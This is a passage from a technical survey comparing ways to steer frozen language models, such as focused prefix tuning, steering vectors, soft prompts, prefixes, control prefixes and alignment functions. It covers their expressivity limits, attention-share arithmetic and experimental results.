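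α × (score with the specific prefix) − (α − 1) × (score with the general prefix)

They set α to 3 for sentiment and 1.1 for topics. Before subtracting, they discard all tokens outside the most probable 80 per cent under the specific prefix, because a large subtraction could otherwise let in nonsense words.

Applying Bayes' rule as before turns this score into α log p(a | x, d) + log p(x | d), plus a constant. The corpus keeps its full weight, and the evidence for the attribute counts α times. With the probabilities in the table and α = 3, the weights before any filtering are 3.2 for "brilliant", 0.30 for "film" and 0.05 for "morning". "Brilliant" dominates, but "film" is still six times as likely as "morning". Focused Prefix Tuning can therefore make words that express the attribute outweigh words that only reflect the style, but it doesn't remove the preference for film talk among neutral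 words.

The two methods are more similar than their formulas make them look. Dividing ACB's score by 1 − λ gives the same balance between attribute and corpus as α = 1 / (1 − λ), so λ = 0.1 corresponds to α = 1.11, close to the value Ma and colleagues chose for topics. The value they chose for sentiment corresponds to a λ of about 0.67.

In their tests, the sentiment score rose from 71.9 with an ordinary prefix to 80.3 with Focused Prefix Tuning, while perplexity changed little (21.8 and 20.5). They measured leftover style by how far the science-topic score was from a neutral 50. The distance was 40.6 with an ordinary prefix, 34.8 with Focused Prefix Tuning and 27.5 for GPT-2 alone, so the method removed a little under half of the shift caused by the ordinary prefix. Some of the style remained in the samples. For example, when asked for a positive continuation of "The last time", GPT-2 with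 both prefixes wrote about seeing a film.

Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting plain GPT-2 instead of the general prefix. The sentiment score fell to 67.9 and the leftover style stayed at 40.0, so the gain depended on subtracting a model of the corpus. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long texts, describes a family of methods that contrast the output with and without an attribute prefix. This contrast amplifies everything the prefix has learned, including the style of film reviews.

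### Removing style from steering vectors

A steering vector, which is added to a frozen model's internal activations during generation, can pick up unwanted style too. The simplest way to make one is to average the activations over texts that have the attribute. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) did this in GPT-2 XL for fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then identified the words most strongly associated with each average. All three averages gave the same list, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the average for general text was subtracted, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and science fiction gave "humankind" and "interstellar".

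For film reviews, it is natural to subtract the average over negative reviews, which cancels whatever positive and negative reviews share. An alignment function has no comparable step. After the subtraction, only features that happen to go with one label remain, for instance if the positive reviews are longer or mostly about comedies. One way to avoid these is to choose better data. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) uses pairs of answers to the same question that differ only in style.

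Where such pairs aren't available, the style has to be removed from the vector itself. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, match each activation from a text with the attribute to the most similar one from a text without it, and take the difference. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each difference from a few recurring components. They steer with one component at a time to find out what it does, and can then remove it if it is unwanted. Their vector for unsafe answers contained components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour accordingly.

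*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of the activations instead. Its method, CCS, starts with the difference between the target concept's average activation and the average over all concepts in the data set. It then keeps only the part of this difference that lies in directions where the target's activations spread more than those of the other concepts. Suppose the difference is (2, 3), the target's spread in the two directions is 4 and 3, and the other concepts' spread is 1 and 5. The target spreads more only in the first direction, so CCS reduces the vector to (2, 0).

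They tested this by planting a confound. For ten concepts, they built one data set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from a single group of topics. They scored the output from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. With the skewed data, the uncleaned vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector was closely aligned with the planted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For CCS, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543, which was 12 per cent lower than with the natural mix. Deleting the topic direction, which requires knowing the topic of every example, gave a score of 0.583.

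## How do soft prompts and prefixes compare with an alignment function?

The main difference is that training a soft prompt or prefix changes the vectors that the frozen model attends to, while training an alignment function changes a network that computes those vectors from a word.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a handful of trained vectors, each with the same dimension as a token embedding, placed before the text's embeddings at the input layer. If the rows of P are the soft prompt's vectors and the rows of X are the text's embeddings, the first layer receives [P ; X] instead of X. The rows of P don't have to match the embedding of any word, but the frozen model processes them like ordinary tokens.

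For an input x and a wanted output y, the training loss is

L(P) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₍:ₜ₎)

Only the numbers in P change during training. One could train a soft prompt for positive sentiment by leaving out x and using positive reviews as y. A soft prompt for negative sentiment would need its own training run on negative reviews.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* tested soft prompts on T5, a family of Google models, with eight language-understanding tasks. On the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning, and even a single vector gave good results. A five-vector soft prompt for this model has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers. On smaller models, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning, and most of these models needed around 20 vectors to do well.

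Freezing a model also preserves unhelpful behavior from its original training. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps marked with special symbols, so it had never had to produce ordinary text. With soft prompts alone, several mid-sized T5 models never learned to give a valid answer on many of the tasks. The remedy was to train each model to continue normal text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in its original training, before freezing it.

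Soft prompts can pick up the subject matter of their training data, much as alignment functions pick up film-review style. When soft prompts were trained on a set of yes/no questions, the vocabulary words closest to the trained vectors often included "science", "technology" and "engineering". About a fifth of the questions were about nature or science.

### Prefixes

Li and Liang started from the observation that the right context can steer a model without any training. Putting "Barack" before a gap makes "Obama" much more likely to fill it. They looked for a context that would do the same for a whole task, and let it consist of arbitrary keys and values instead of words. If hᵢ stands for the keys and values at position i in all layers, and zᵢ for the token there, then

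hᵢ = P[i] if position i belongs to the prefix

hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₁, …, hᵢ₋₁) otherwise

The model reads the keys and values for the prefix positions from the trained table P and computes nothing at those positions. The loss has the same form as for soft prompts. In the restaurant task, x is a data table with entries such as "type: coffee shop", and y is a sentence that describes the restaurant.

For this task Li and Liang used five prefix positions with GPT-2 medium, which gives

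5 positions × 24 layers × 2 vectors × 1,024 numbers = 245,760 numbers

or 0.07 per cent of the roughly 345 million weights they count in the model. Each position has 49,152 numbers, exactly as many as an alignment function produces for a one-token attribute.

In GPT-2, any soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix. The soft prompt's vectors come first and cannot attend to the text after them, so their keys and values are the same for every text and can be stored as a prefix. But not every prefix is equivalent to a soft prompt, because a prefix can set each of the 48 key and value vectors at a position independently, whereas in a soft prompt 1,024 numbers determine all of them.

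T5 is different because its encoder, the part that reads the input, lets positions attend in both directions. The encoder's states for a soft prompt therefore change with the text. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* describes this as an advantage over prefixes, whose vectors are the same for every input.

### Why a network generates the prefix

When Li and Liang trained the numbers in P directly, training was unstable. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values, and performance was slightly worse. They therefore trained a smaller table P′, with 512 numbers per position, together with a network that expands each row:

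P[i] = MLP(P′[i])

For five positions, P′ has 2,560 numbers, but the network produces 49,152 outputs for each position. If its last layer takes 512 inputs, that layer alone has about 25 million weights, a hundred times as many as the finished prefix. After training, P′ no longer changes, so the network's output doesn't either, and the operator can store P and delete P′ and the network.

*Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why computing the prefix with a network works better than training it directly. The network computes the key and the value at each position from the same row of P′, so the two share a structure, and training needs fewer examples to find good keys and values. However, the network requires extra memory during training. An alignment function also ties each key to its value, since both come from the model's encoding of the same word.

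Better starting values may make the network unnecessary. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) directly trained the keys and values of prefixes for Llama models, to replace long documents such as a collection of patient records. The model answered 29.9 per cent of questions about the patient records correctly when the keys and values started at random, 51.3 per cent when they started from those of randomly chosen tokens, and 55.3 per cent when they started from those of the document's first tokens.

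Li and Liang had seen a similar effect when they had little training data. Starting the prefix from random values gave poor and erratic results, while starting it from the activations of real words worked much better. Relevant words such as "summarization" worked slightly better than irrelevant ones such as "elephant", but even "elephant" beat random values. An alignment function doesn't automatically share this benefit, because if its own weights start out random, they at first scramble the real word's activations before passing them to the model.

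### Depth, position and length

Li and Liang tested whether the deeper layers matter by training vectors at the input layer only, which amounts to a soft prompt. The scores below are for the restaurant task, which has about 50,000 examples.

| What they trained | Numbers in the result | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix, 5 positions in every layer | 245,760 | 69.7 |
| 20 vectors at the input layer | 20,480 | 61.9 |
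| 10 vectors at the input layer | 10,240 | 62.2 |
| 1 vector at the input layer | 1,024 | 48.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 345 million | 68.2 |

The prefix has 24 times as many numbers as the ten input vectors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. However, doubling the input vectors from 10 to 20 did not improve BLEU, which suggests that adding more would not have closed the gap. Soft prompts did match full fine-tuning on the largest T5, but that model is about 30 times the size of GPT-2 medium, and most of its tasks required only a short answer instead of a full sentence.

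Li and Liang also tried placing the trained keys and values between the data table and the description. This scored 67.9 with one position and 66.7 with 20. They attribute the small loss to the fact that vectors placed there can't influence how the model processes the table. The result for one position is encouraging for alignment functions, which usually supply only one or two, because a single position with free keys and values in every layer came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning.

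Test performance improved as prefixes got longer, up to about 10 positions for describing data tables and about 200 for summarising news articles, then fell slightly. Training loss kept falling beyond these lengths, which suggests overfitting. An alignment function has no comparable length setting, because the number of tokens in the attribute fixes the number of positions. Its capacity depends on the size of the network F.

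On news summaries, a prefix scored lower than full fine-tuning, with a ROUGE-L of 36.05 against 37.25, even when the prefix was 2 per cent the size of the model. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with human-written text. The prefix did better than fine-tuning when data was scarce, leading by an average of 2.9 BLEU points on training sets of 50 to 500 examples, and on topics missing from the training data.

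### Free vectors or a function of a word

A prefix for "business" has no built-in connection to the word "business" or to the prefix for "sports", so adding "military" means collecting military texts and training another prefix. With an alignment function, the operator can enter a word the function was not trained on, as Yu and colleagues did with "military".

Because the trained attributes share one network, each update to F on business articles also changes its output for "sports". This can help if the topics have something in common and hurt if they don't. Separate prefixes cannot interfere with one another, but each one learns only from the examples with its own label.

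Storage matters little in choosing between prefixes and an alignment function F, because both are tiny next to GPT-2. Five-position prefixes for the 14 DBpedia topics would have 3.4 million parameters in total, while an F that works on whole vectors and is shared throughout has 2.1 million for any number of topics. F is smaller when there are nine or more topics.

It is harder to say which method controls an attribute better. Yu and colleagues mention prefix-tuning as concurrent work but did not test it. Ma and colleagues' ordinary prefixes scored slightly higher for sentiment than the best alignment function, but the two groups trained on different sets of reviews, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

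### Control Prefixes

Clive, Cao and Rei (2021), in *CONTROL PREFIXES for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, combined a general prefix for the task with a smaller control prefix for each attribute label. With C for the control prefix that belongs to the label of the current example, and P for the general prefix, the keys and values in each layer become

K″ = [C_K ; P_K ; K]

V″ = [C_V ; P_V ; V]

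This looks like the formula for an alignment function with a corpus representation, except that the general prefix stays in place during generation. Yu and colleagues wanted the attribute without the corpus, while Clive and colleagues also wanted the best task performance.

Control prefixes also resemble an alignment function during training, because shared networks produce the vectors for every attribute. Clive and colleagues passed the general prefix and all the control prefixes through the same networks, one for each of the three kinds of attention in the models they used (T5-large and BART-large). When they gave the control prefixes separate networks, training became unstable and the results got worse. The networks differ from an alignment function in their input, which is a set of trained vectors for each label rather than the encoding of a word. These vectors start with no connection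 to the label's meaning.

A new label therefore has no input of its own. Clive and colleagues faced this problem in WebNLG, a task of describing facts from DBpedia, where five categories appear only in the test data. They compared category names using GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and gave each new category the control prefix of the most similar known one. "Athlete", for example, received the prefix for "SportsTeam". The BLEU score was 56.41, against 56.35 with a single prefix trained for unknown categories. The gap was 0.37 points on a later version of the test. These differences are small, so the category names evidently added little.

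The gains over an ordinary prefix depended on the attribute. Adding the category raised the overall WebNLG score only from 61.73 to 61.94. In sentence simplification, control prefixes for properties such as output length relative to input length raised SARI, a score for simplified text, from 40.12 to 43.58. Fully fine-tuned BART with control tokens for the same properties scored 43.63. Clive and colleagues also tried replacing the control prefixes with trainable control tokens at the input layer. These did consistently worse on the description and summary tasks, which supports Li and Liang's finding that access to every layer helps.

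Other methods train adapters instead of vectors that the model attends to. *LiFi* (Shi, Cai and Yang, 2024) inserts a set of adapters into a frozen GPT-2 medium for each attribute and blends the sets according to a classifier's scores, so an article can count as partly sports and partly business. When LiFi steered neutral prompts towards positive sentiment, a classifier gave the output an average 99 per cent probability of being positive, compared with 83 per cent for DisCup, which uses prefixes. LiFi's more detailed labels may account for some of that lead.

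| Method | What is trained | Where it enters | Shared across attributes? | Accepts a new attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | A few vectors | Input layer | Usually not | Only with new training |
| Prefix | Keys and values for a few positions | Every attention layer | Usually not | Only with new training |
| Control Prefixes | A general prefix and one prefix per label | Every attention layer | General prefix and training networks | By borrowing a similar label's prefix |
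| Alignment function | A network that transforms the encoding of a word | Every attention layer | Yes | Yes, any word or phrase |
| LiFi | A set of adapters per attribute | Inside every layer | Only the rule for blending them | Only with new training |

### Soft prompts and prefixes in 2026

LoRA is now the standard way to adapt a model with little compute, but researchers still use soft prompts for specialised tasks. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses them to encourage exploration when training a model to reason with reinforcement learning. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares them with LoRA for adapting models that process images and text from only a few examples.

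An application closer to attribute control is fitting an AI judge, a language model that rates chatbot answers, to the standards of human raters. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used answers from shopping chatbots that three people had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. For each scale, they trained a soft prompt of 32 vectors on 9,615 answers, computing the loss only on the score the judge has to produce. They did this for four frozen Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights.

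On 1,941 other answers, the soft prompts improved agreement with the human raters in all 12 combinations of model and scale. The measure was Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. For the smallest Qwen, α on bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75. The largest Qwen had a higher α than two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three scales.

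The starting scores were so low partly because the models did not use the rating scale properly. The smallest Qwen gave almost every answer a 1 or a 2 for bias, and the larger Llama partly reversed the toxicity scale. Flipping its scores raised α from −0.54 to 0.39. A fuller written instruction also helped. Given the human raters' guideline, the largest Qwen went from −0.40 to 0.76 on toxicity without any training. The soft prompts did better still, so the vectors added something the guideline had not.

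Janusko and colleagues replaced the entire written instruction with trained soft prompts to test how much the vectors could encode. The largest Qwen model agreed with the raters at least as well as before, but the larger Llama model's agreement on toxicity fell from α = 0.75 to 0.58. Soft prompts trained on the chatbot answers also improved toxicity ratings on a separate set of texts, though agreement there was lower. Untrained random vectors did worse than trained ones in nearly all cases, so the gains did not come merely from disturbing the input.

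A group's rating habits are an attribute that no single word describes, so an alignment function would have little to start from. The judges output only a single digit, however, so these results can't be used to assess fluency. Janusko and colleagues did not compare soft prompts with LoRA or test whether a soft prompt trained for one model works in another.

Prefixes are now also used to store documents. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends Eyuboglu and colleagues' method to large collections, with prefixes 10 to 100 times shorter than the texts they replace. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared prefixes with LoRA on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the stored document. As the trained module grew from 0.15 to about 1 gigabyte, accuracy fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent with LoRA, but only to 54.3 with a prefix.

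Prefixes did less well in broader tests. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Cartridges++* that prefixes trained on a document made frozen Qwen and Gemma models worse at answering unrelated questions and following instructions, and did more harm than giving the models the whole document. Removing the prefix for unrelated questions returned accuracy almost to its original level, and including 5 per cent general examples in the training material prevented much of the damage.

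## How far can added vectors change a model whose weights are fixed?

Within one attention layer, added vectors simply mix their values into the layer's original output, in proportion to the attention they receive. Their effect over many layers is much harder to bound, and researchers disagree about how far they can change the model's behavior.

### The share of attention

Take one of the heads in an attention layer and one position in the text. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of the n text keys for the query at that position, and v₁, …, vₙ the corresponding values. Without added vectors, the output is

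o = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / T, where T = Σ exp(sⱼ)

Now place m vectors in front of the text, with scores r₁, …, rₘ and values u₁, …, uₘ, and let R = Σ exp(rᵢ). The softmax divides by the total over text keys and added keys together, so the new output is

o′ = [Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ + Σ exp(rᵢ) uᵢ] / (T + R)

The first sum is T times the old output o. The second is R times ū, the average of the added values weighted by the attention each one gets. Writing α = R / (T + R) for the share of attention that the added keys win gives

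o′ = (1 − α) o + α ū

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derived this identity for prefixes, and it also holds for the keys and values from an alignment function. In "The soup was", the extra position received 40 per cent of the attention. The old output was (2.9, 0) and the added value was (0, 3), so the new output is 0.6 × (2.9, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 3), or about (1.7, 1.2).

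The share α depends on the length of the text, because every new token adds a term to T. Suppose a single attribute key has a score of 2 and every text key has a score of 0. Since e² is about 7.4, the attribute's share over n tokens is 7.4 / (7.4 + n). The share is 42 per cent over 10 tokens, 7 per cent over 100 and 0.7 per cent over 1,000. For a share of 42 per cent over 1,000 tokens, the model would need one attribute key with a score of 6.6, or 100 keys with a score of 2.

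This suggests that an attribute representation of one or two vectors may have less influence as a text gets longer. Yu and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to show this, because they generated at most 40 tokens, and at that length the share in the example is still 16 per cent. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because real scores vary widely and a head whose queries match the attribute key very well can keep attending to it for longer. The text also helps to sustain the attribute, since a review that opens with praise is likely to continue with praise even if the added vectors no longer have much effect.

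### What a prefix can't change within a layer

Adding vectors multiplies the attention weight of every text token by the same factor, 1 − α. In the soup example, "soup" gets 2.7 times as much attention as "was" both with and without the extra position. Petrov and colleagues conclude that within a layer, a prefix can't change the relative attention among the text's words, and can only scale down their attention weights and add a vector to the output. Full fine-tuning changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so it can make a head attend to different words.

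If the attribute is a single token, each head has only one added value, so ū is the same for every text. The text determines only how far the output moves towards ū. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so the alignment function's output for "positive" is 384 fixed targets, each with a key used to compute how far the head's output moves towards it.

With several added vectors, ū can vary with the text, because different queries can give more weight to different vectors. Petrov and colleagues found that it varied little with trained prefixes, because the model divided its attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. In their version of the method, the model's frozen matrices compute both a key and a value from each trained vector. They suspect that the vector's two goals, attracting attention and carrying the right content, conflict. Li and Liang's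 prefixes and Yu and colleagues' alignment functions supply keys and values as separate vectors, which should ease the conflict.

To test these limits in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 per cent of the time. They then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy, while a prefix of one vector stayed at 0 per cent. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it attend to the largest first.

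A prefix did much better when the model already had the skill. Another small transformer learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90 and 98 per cent. Prefixes of 12 vectors could also combine skills in a deeper model, which reached 93 per cent on sorting in ascending order and then adding 1. Accuracy was 1 per cent on an unrelated task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. LoRA with the same number of trainable weights as such a prefix reached 92 per cent on that task in a similar model.

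Controlling sentiment is much more like choosing among known tasks than learning to count. GPT-2's training text contained plenty of both praise and complaint, so an alignment function only has to make one of them more likely.

### What changes in the next layer

The restriction on relative attention applies to a single layer with fixed inputs. In the next layer, the inputs have already changed. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between and a prefix of one vector. Let tᵢ be the first layer's old output at position i, αᵢ the prefix's share of attention there, and μ the added value. The second layer then receives (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ + αᵢ μ. Its attention scores come from a frozen matrix H, which combines the steps that produce queries and keys, so the score that position i gives to position j is

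(1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)αⱼ tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ

The first term is the old score scaled down. The second depends on the word at position j, so the prefix can now change how attention is divided among the words. Suppose the old scores of "soup" and "was" were 2 and 1, α is 0.4 everywhere, and μᵀHtⱼ is 0 for "soup" and 10 for "was". The first two terms then add up to 0.7 for "soup" and 2.8 for "was", and the other two are the same for both words. "Was" now gets more attention than "soup", although the model's weights haven't changed.

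Each new term in the formula depends on the content of at most one position, so the new terms can't add a rule such as "attend to digits equal to this one", which depends on both positions together. Full fine-tuning can add such a rule by changing H. Real models have more layers, with non-linear steps between them, which makes it difficult to say what a prefix can't do. In the first version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues called prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. In the later conference version, they wrote "potentially less expressive" and left open how far their results apply to large models.

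### Proofs that a prefix can do almost anything

Varying a single trained vector can make a frozen model produce a wide variety of text. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied one trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token texts, and their search was far from complete. They also proved that a transformer can be built to generate any text of a given length when it is given the right vector at the start.

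*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by the same three researchers, proves that a prefix can make a single attention head with suitable frozen weights approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere, the set of vectors of a fixed length. A prefix can also make a transformer approximate functions from sequences to sequences if the transformer's depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Greater precision requires a longer prefix but not a larger model.

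This is consistent with the earlier result about relative attention, as the identity shows. If α is close to 1, the head's output is almost entirely ū, and with enough added vectors ū can take a different value for every query. Suppose a prefix has two keys, (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a text key has a score of 2. A query of (1, 0) gives the first added key a score of 10 and more than 99.9 per cent of the attention, so the head outputs almost exactly the first added value. A query of (0, 1) does the same for the second. The prefix works as a lookup table, and adding more entries makes the approximation finer. The relative attention among the text's words stays the same, but it barely affects the output because those words receive almost no attention.

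Petrov (2025) resolves the apparent contradiction along these lines in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers. He concludes that choosing a model's input can be as powerful as retraining it, in terms of what the model can represent.

However, the proofs require the right frozen weights. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any sequence function in a broad class if it gets the right soft prompt, but also that there are data sets a given single layer can't memorise with a soft prompt of any length. GPT-2's weights were trained on web text, not chosen to make prefixes powerful. An alignment function also supplies only one or two vectors, far fewer than a lookup table with thousands of entries.

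Even if a suitable prefix exists, training may not find it. *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformer* proves that training converges for extremely long prefixes, but only in a simplified setting.

### Which tasks a prompt can select

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains prompting through Bayesian prediction. In this account, a well-trained model assigns probabilities to the kinds of sequence it might be processing and updates them with every token. A prompt supplies evidence, so it can make the model behave as if it had already recognised one familiar kind of sequence, but the prompt may be unable to produce an arbitrary mixture of kinds.

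They tested this with coin flips, for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. They trained a small transformer on sequences from coins whose chance of heads was anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, then froze it and trained soft prompts of six vectors. For a coin with a bias of 20 per cent, the soft prompt made the transformer's predictions optimal. They also tried every sequence of six ordinary flips as a prompt, and none did as well.

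In the other task, each sequence came from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability, with biases of 20 and 80 per cent. The soft prompt improved the predictions but didn't make them optimal, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached the optimum. This fits the theory, because a sequence of flips can concentrate the ideal predictor's probability near 20 per cent, near 80 per cent or near fair, but no sequence can split it between 20 and 80 with nothing in between.

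Positive sentiment is closer to the single coin, since it is one familiar kind of text. An attribute such as "strong opinions", which covers very positive and very negative reviews but not lukewarm ones, looks more like the two coins. The analogy is loose, because the range of text a language model has learned to predict is far more complex than a range of coin biases. Genewein and colleagues also note that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for a large model.

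Soft prompts also had an effect that the Bayesian account does not cover: they made an untrained transformer, with random weights, predict coin flips almost optimally. The predictions stayed that good only up to 50 flips, the length used to train the prompts, and then quickly got worse. With the trained transformer and the single coin, they remained nearly optimal up to 200 flips. Vectors may therefore fail, though not inevitably, on sequences longer than those used to train them.

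### Why do prefixes sometimes do worse than LoRA?

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that prefixes fail because they can't change attention patterns. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and found that in its last layer, leaving out attention on the prefix itself, the attention pattern was clearly different from the base model's. They examined only one input from each of two data sets, but the result is what we would expect from Petrov and colleagues' two-layer formula. The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis, since the restriction within a layer is a mathematical fact but doesn't prevent large changes in attention in later layers.

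Some of the results are strikingly poor. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave each method one training example per category, 6 to 28 in all, and measured its accuracy on three classification tasks. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Task | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 28 emotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 14 topics | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
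| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Dates | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28 emotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 14 topics | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Dates | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 |

LLaMA2 with a prefix did little better than chance on the questions about dates, where guessing among the six possible answers would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues blame competition between the prefix and the input. If the prefix is long compared with the input, α is large, and the model loses much of the input's information. The prefix has little effect when the input is much longer, because α is then small. To support this, they compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without a prefix, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. The score was 0.88 with 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with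 0.998 for LoRA.

The model with frozen weights and a prefix had moved much further from the base model than the one whose weights had been changed by LoRA. Freezing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay closer to its original behaviour than a retrained model would. However, the measurement covers one layer of one model, and a change in internal states isn't necessarily a loss of quality.

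The evidence for competition as the cause is weaker. The similarity scores show that longer prefixes change the model more, but not that these changes lowered its accuracy. The training settings may also have put prefixes at a disadvantage. Wang, Chen and colleagues report a single low learning rate, and prefixes can be very sensitive to that setting. Li and Liang's prefixes had beaten full fine-tuning on small training sets, though not on sets this small.

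To remove the competition, Wang, Chen and colleagues took the prefix out of the softmax. Their method leaves the old attention output at full strength and adds a term computed from the query:

o′ = o + φ(q)ᵀM

Here q is the query, φ is a fixed non-linear function and M is a trained matrix. There is no α, so the text's length no longer dilutes the added term. The method beat LoRA in all six comparisons, scoring 45.2 per cent on emotions with LLaMA2 and 71.2 on dates. These results don't establish the cause either, because M is also more flexible than a prefix. The term M adds varied in many more directions from one word to the next than the term an ordinary prefix adds.

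Other recent results suggest that ordinary prefixes can suit modern models and long texts. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a large collection of worked solutions and tested the model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With a prefix, it answered 41.9 per cent correctly, more than with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and its reasoning was 34 per cent shorter than after full fine-tuning. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before answering. If dilution were as severe as in the example with a single key, the prefix should have had almost no effect by the end of such a text. However, Gupta and colleagues tried prefixes of up to 1,024 vectors, whereas an alignment function typically supplies one or two.

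Their theory explains why the number of vectors matters. Within a layer, the output is a weighted average of values, so it can only point in directions that the values provide. A prefix of m vectors can add up to m new directions. LoRA applied to the values can add no more than its rank, and no more than the number of independent directions in the text's own vectors, because it only changes the values computed from those vectors. A prefix of 100 vectors can therefore add more directions than LoRA with a rank of 8, while the alignment function's single vector for "positive" can add at most one.

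Gupta and colleagues also found that typically 70 to 90 per cent of the trained values' squared length lay outside the directions that the base model mainly uses for its own values. Trained prefixes thus introduce signals that the later layers rarely received during their original training. These signals improved the model's reasoning in this case, but unfamiliar signals may not always be harmless.

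### Exact restoration and unlimited drift

Removing the added vectors restores the base model exactly, because α is then 0 in every head. Removing LoRA's additions does the same if the operator has stored them separately from the original weights. An operator who removes the vectors partway through a text must also recompute the stored keys and values from the text so far, because those from the second layer on reflect the vectors. Even then, words the model generated under the vectors' influence remain in the text and continue to affect what follows.

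Petrov and colleagues argue that prefixes avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. In their four-task experiment, the prefix for ascending order raised accuracy on that task from 25 to 95 per cent and lowered it to 0 on the other three. The other skills were not lost, in the sense that they were still in the weights and removing the prefix would restore them, but the model could not use them with the prefix in place. That was the purpose of the prefix in this experiment, but the same effect would be unwanted in an attribute representation that left the model unable to write about anything except films.

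The identity also shows why the architecture sets no limit on such effects. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

o′ − o = α (ū − o)

The share α can't exceed 1, but ū can be any vector. When the added value comes from a written word, the model's frozen matrices keep it within a range that the later layers were trained on. The last step of an alignment function is linear, so its output isn't limited to that range. GPT-2 rescales the vectors each layer receives, but an added value that dominates before the rescaling still dominates afterwards.

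Training limits the drift only on texts like the training sentences, and length alone can make a text unlike them. In the example with a single key, the attribute's share of attention is 58 times smaller over 1,000 tokens than over 10. Training on long texts could compensate by making the added value 58 times as large. Placed before a ten-token prompt, that value would then shift the output 58 times as much as the original value would.

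## Does the frozen model stay more fluent and diverse than a fine-tuned one?

Freezing a model's weights doesn't limit how much added vectors can change its output, so only tests of the generated text can show whether it stays fluent and diverse. In Yu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the frozen model with the best version of the alignment function stayed close to the base model in fluency and diversity, while full fine-tuning did worse on both. Their topic experiments are much less clear evidence that the frozen model does better, and all the results depend on measures with known faults.

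### Perplexity

Perplexity condenses the probabilities that a scoring model gives to a text's tokens into one number. For m tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍:ₜ₎) )

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each had a probability of 0.1. Yu and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 medium and scored it with GPT-2 large.

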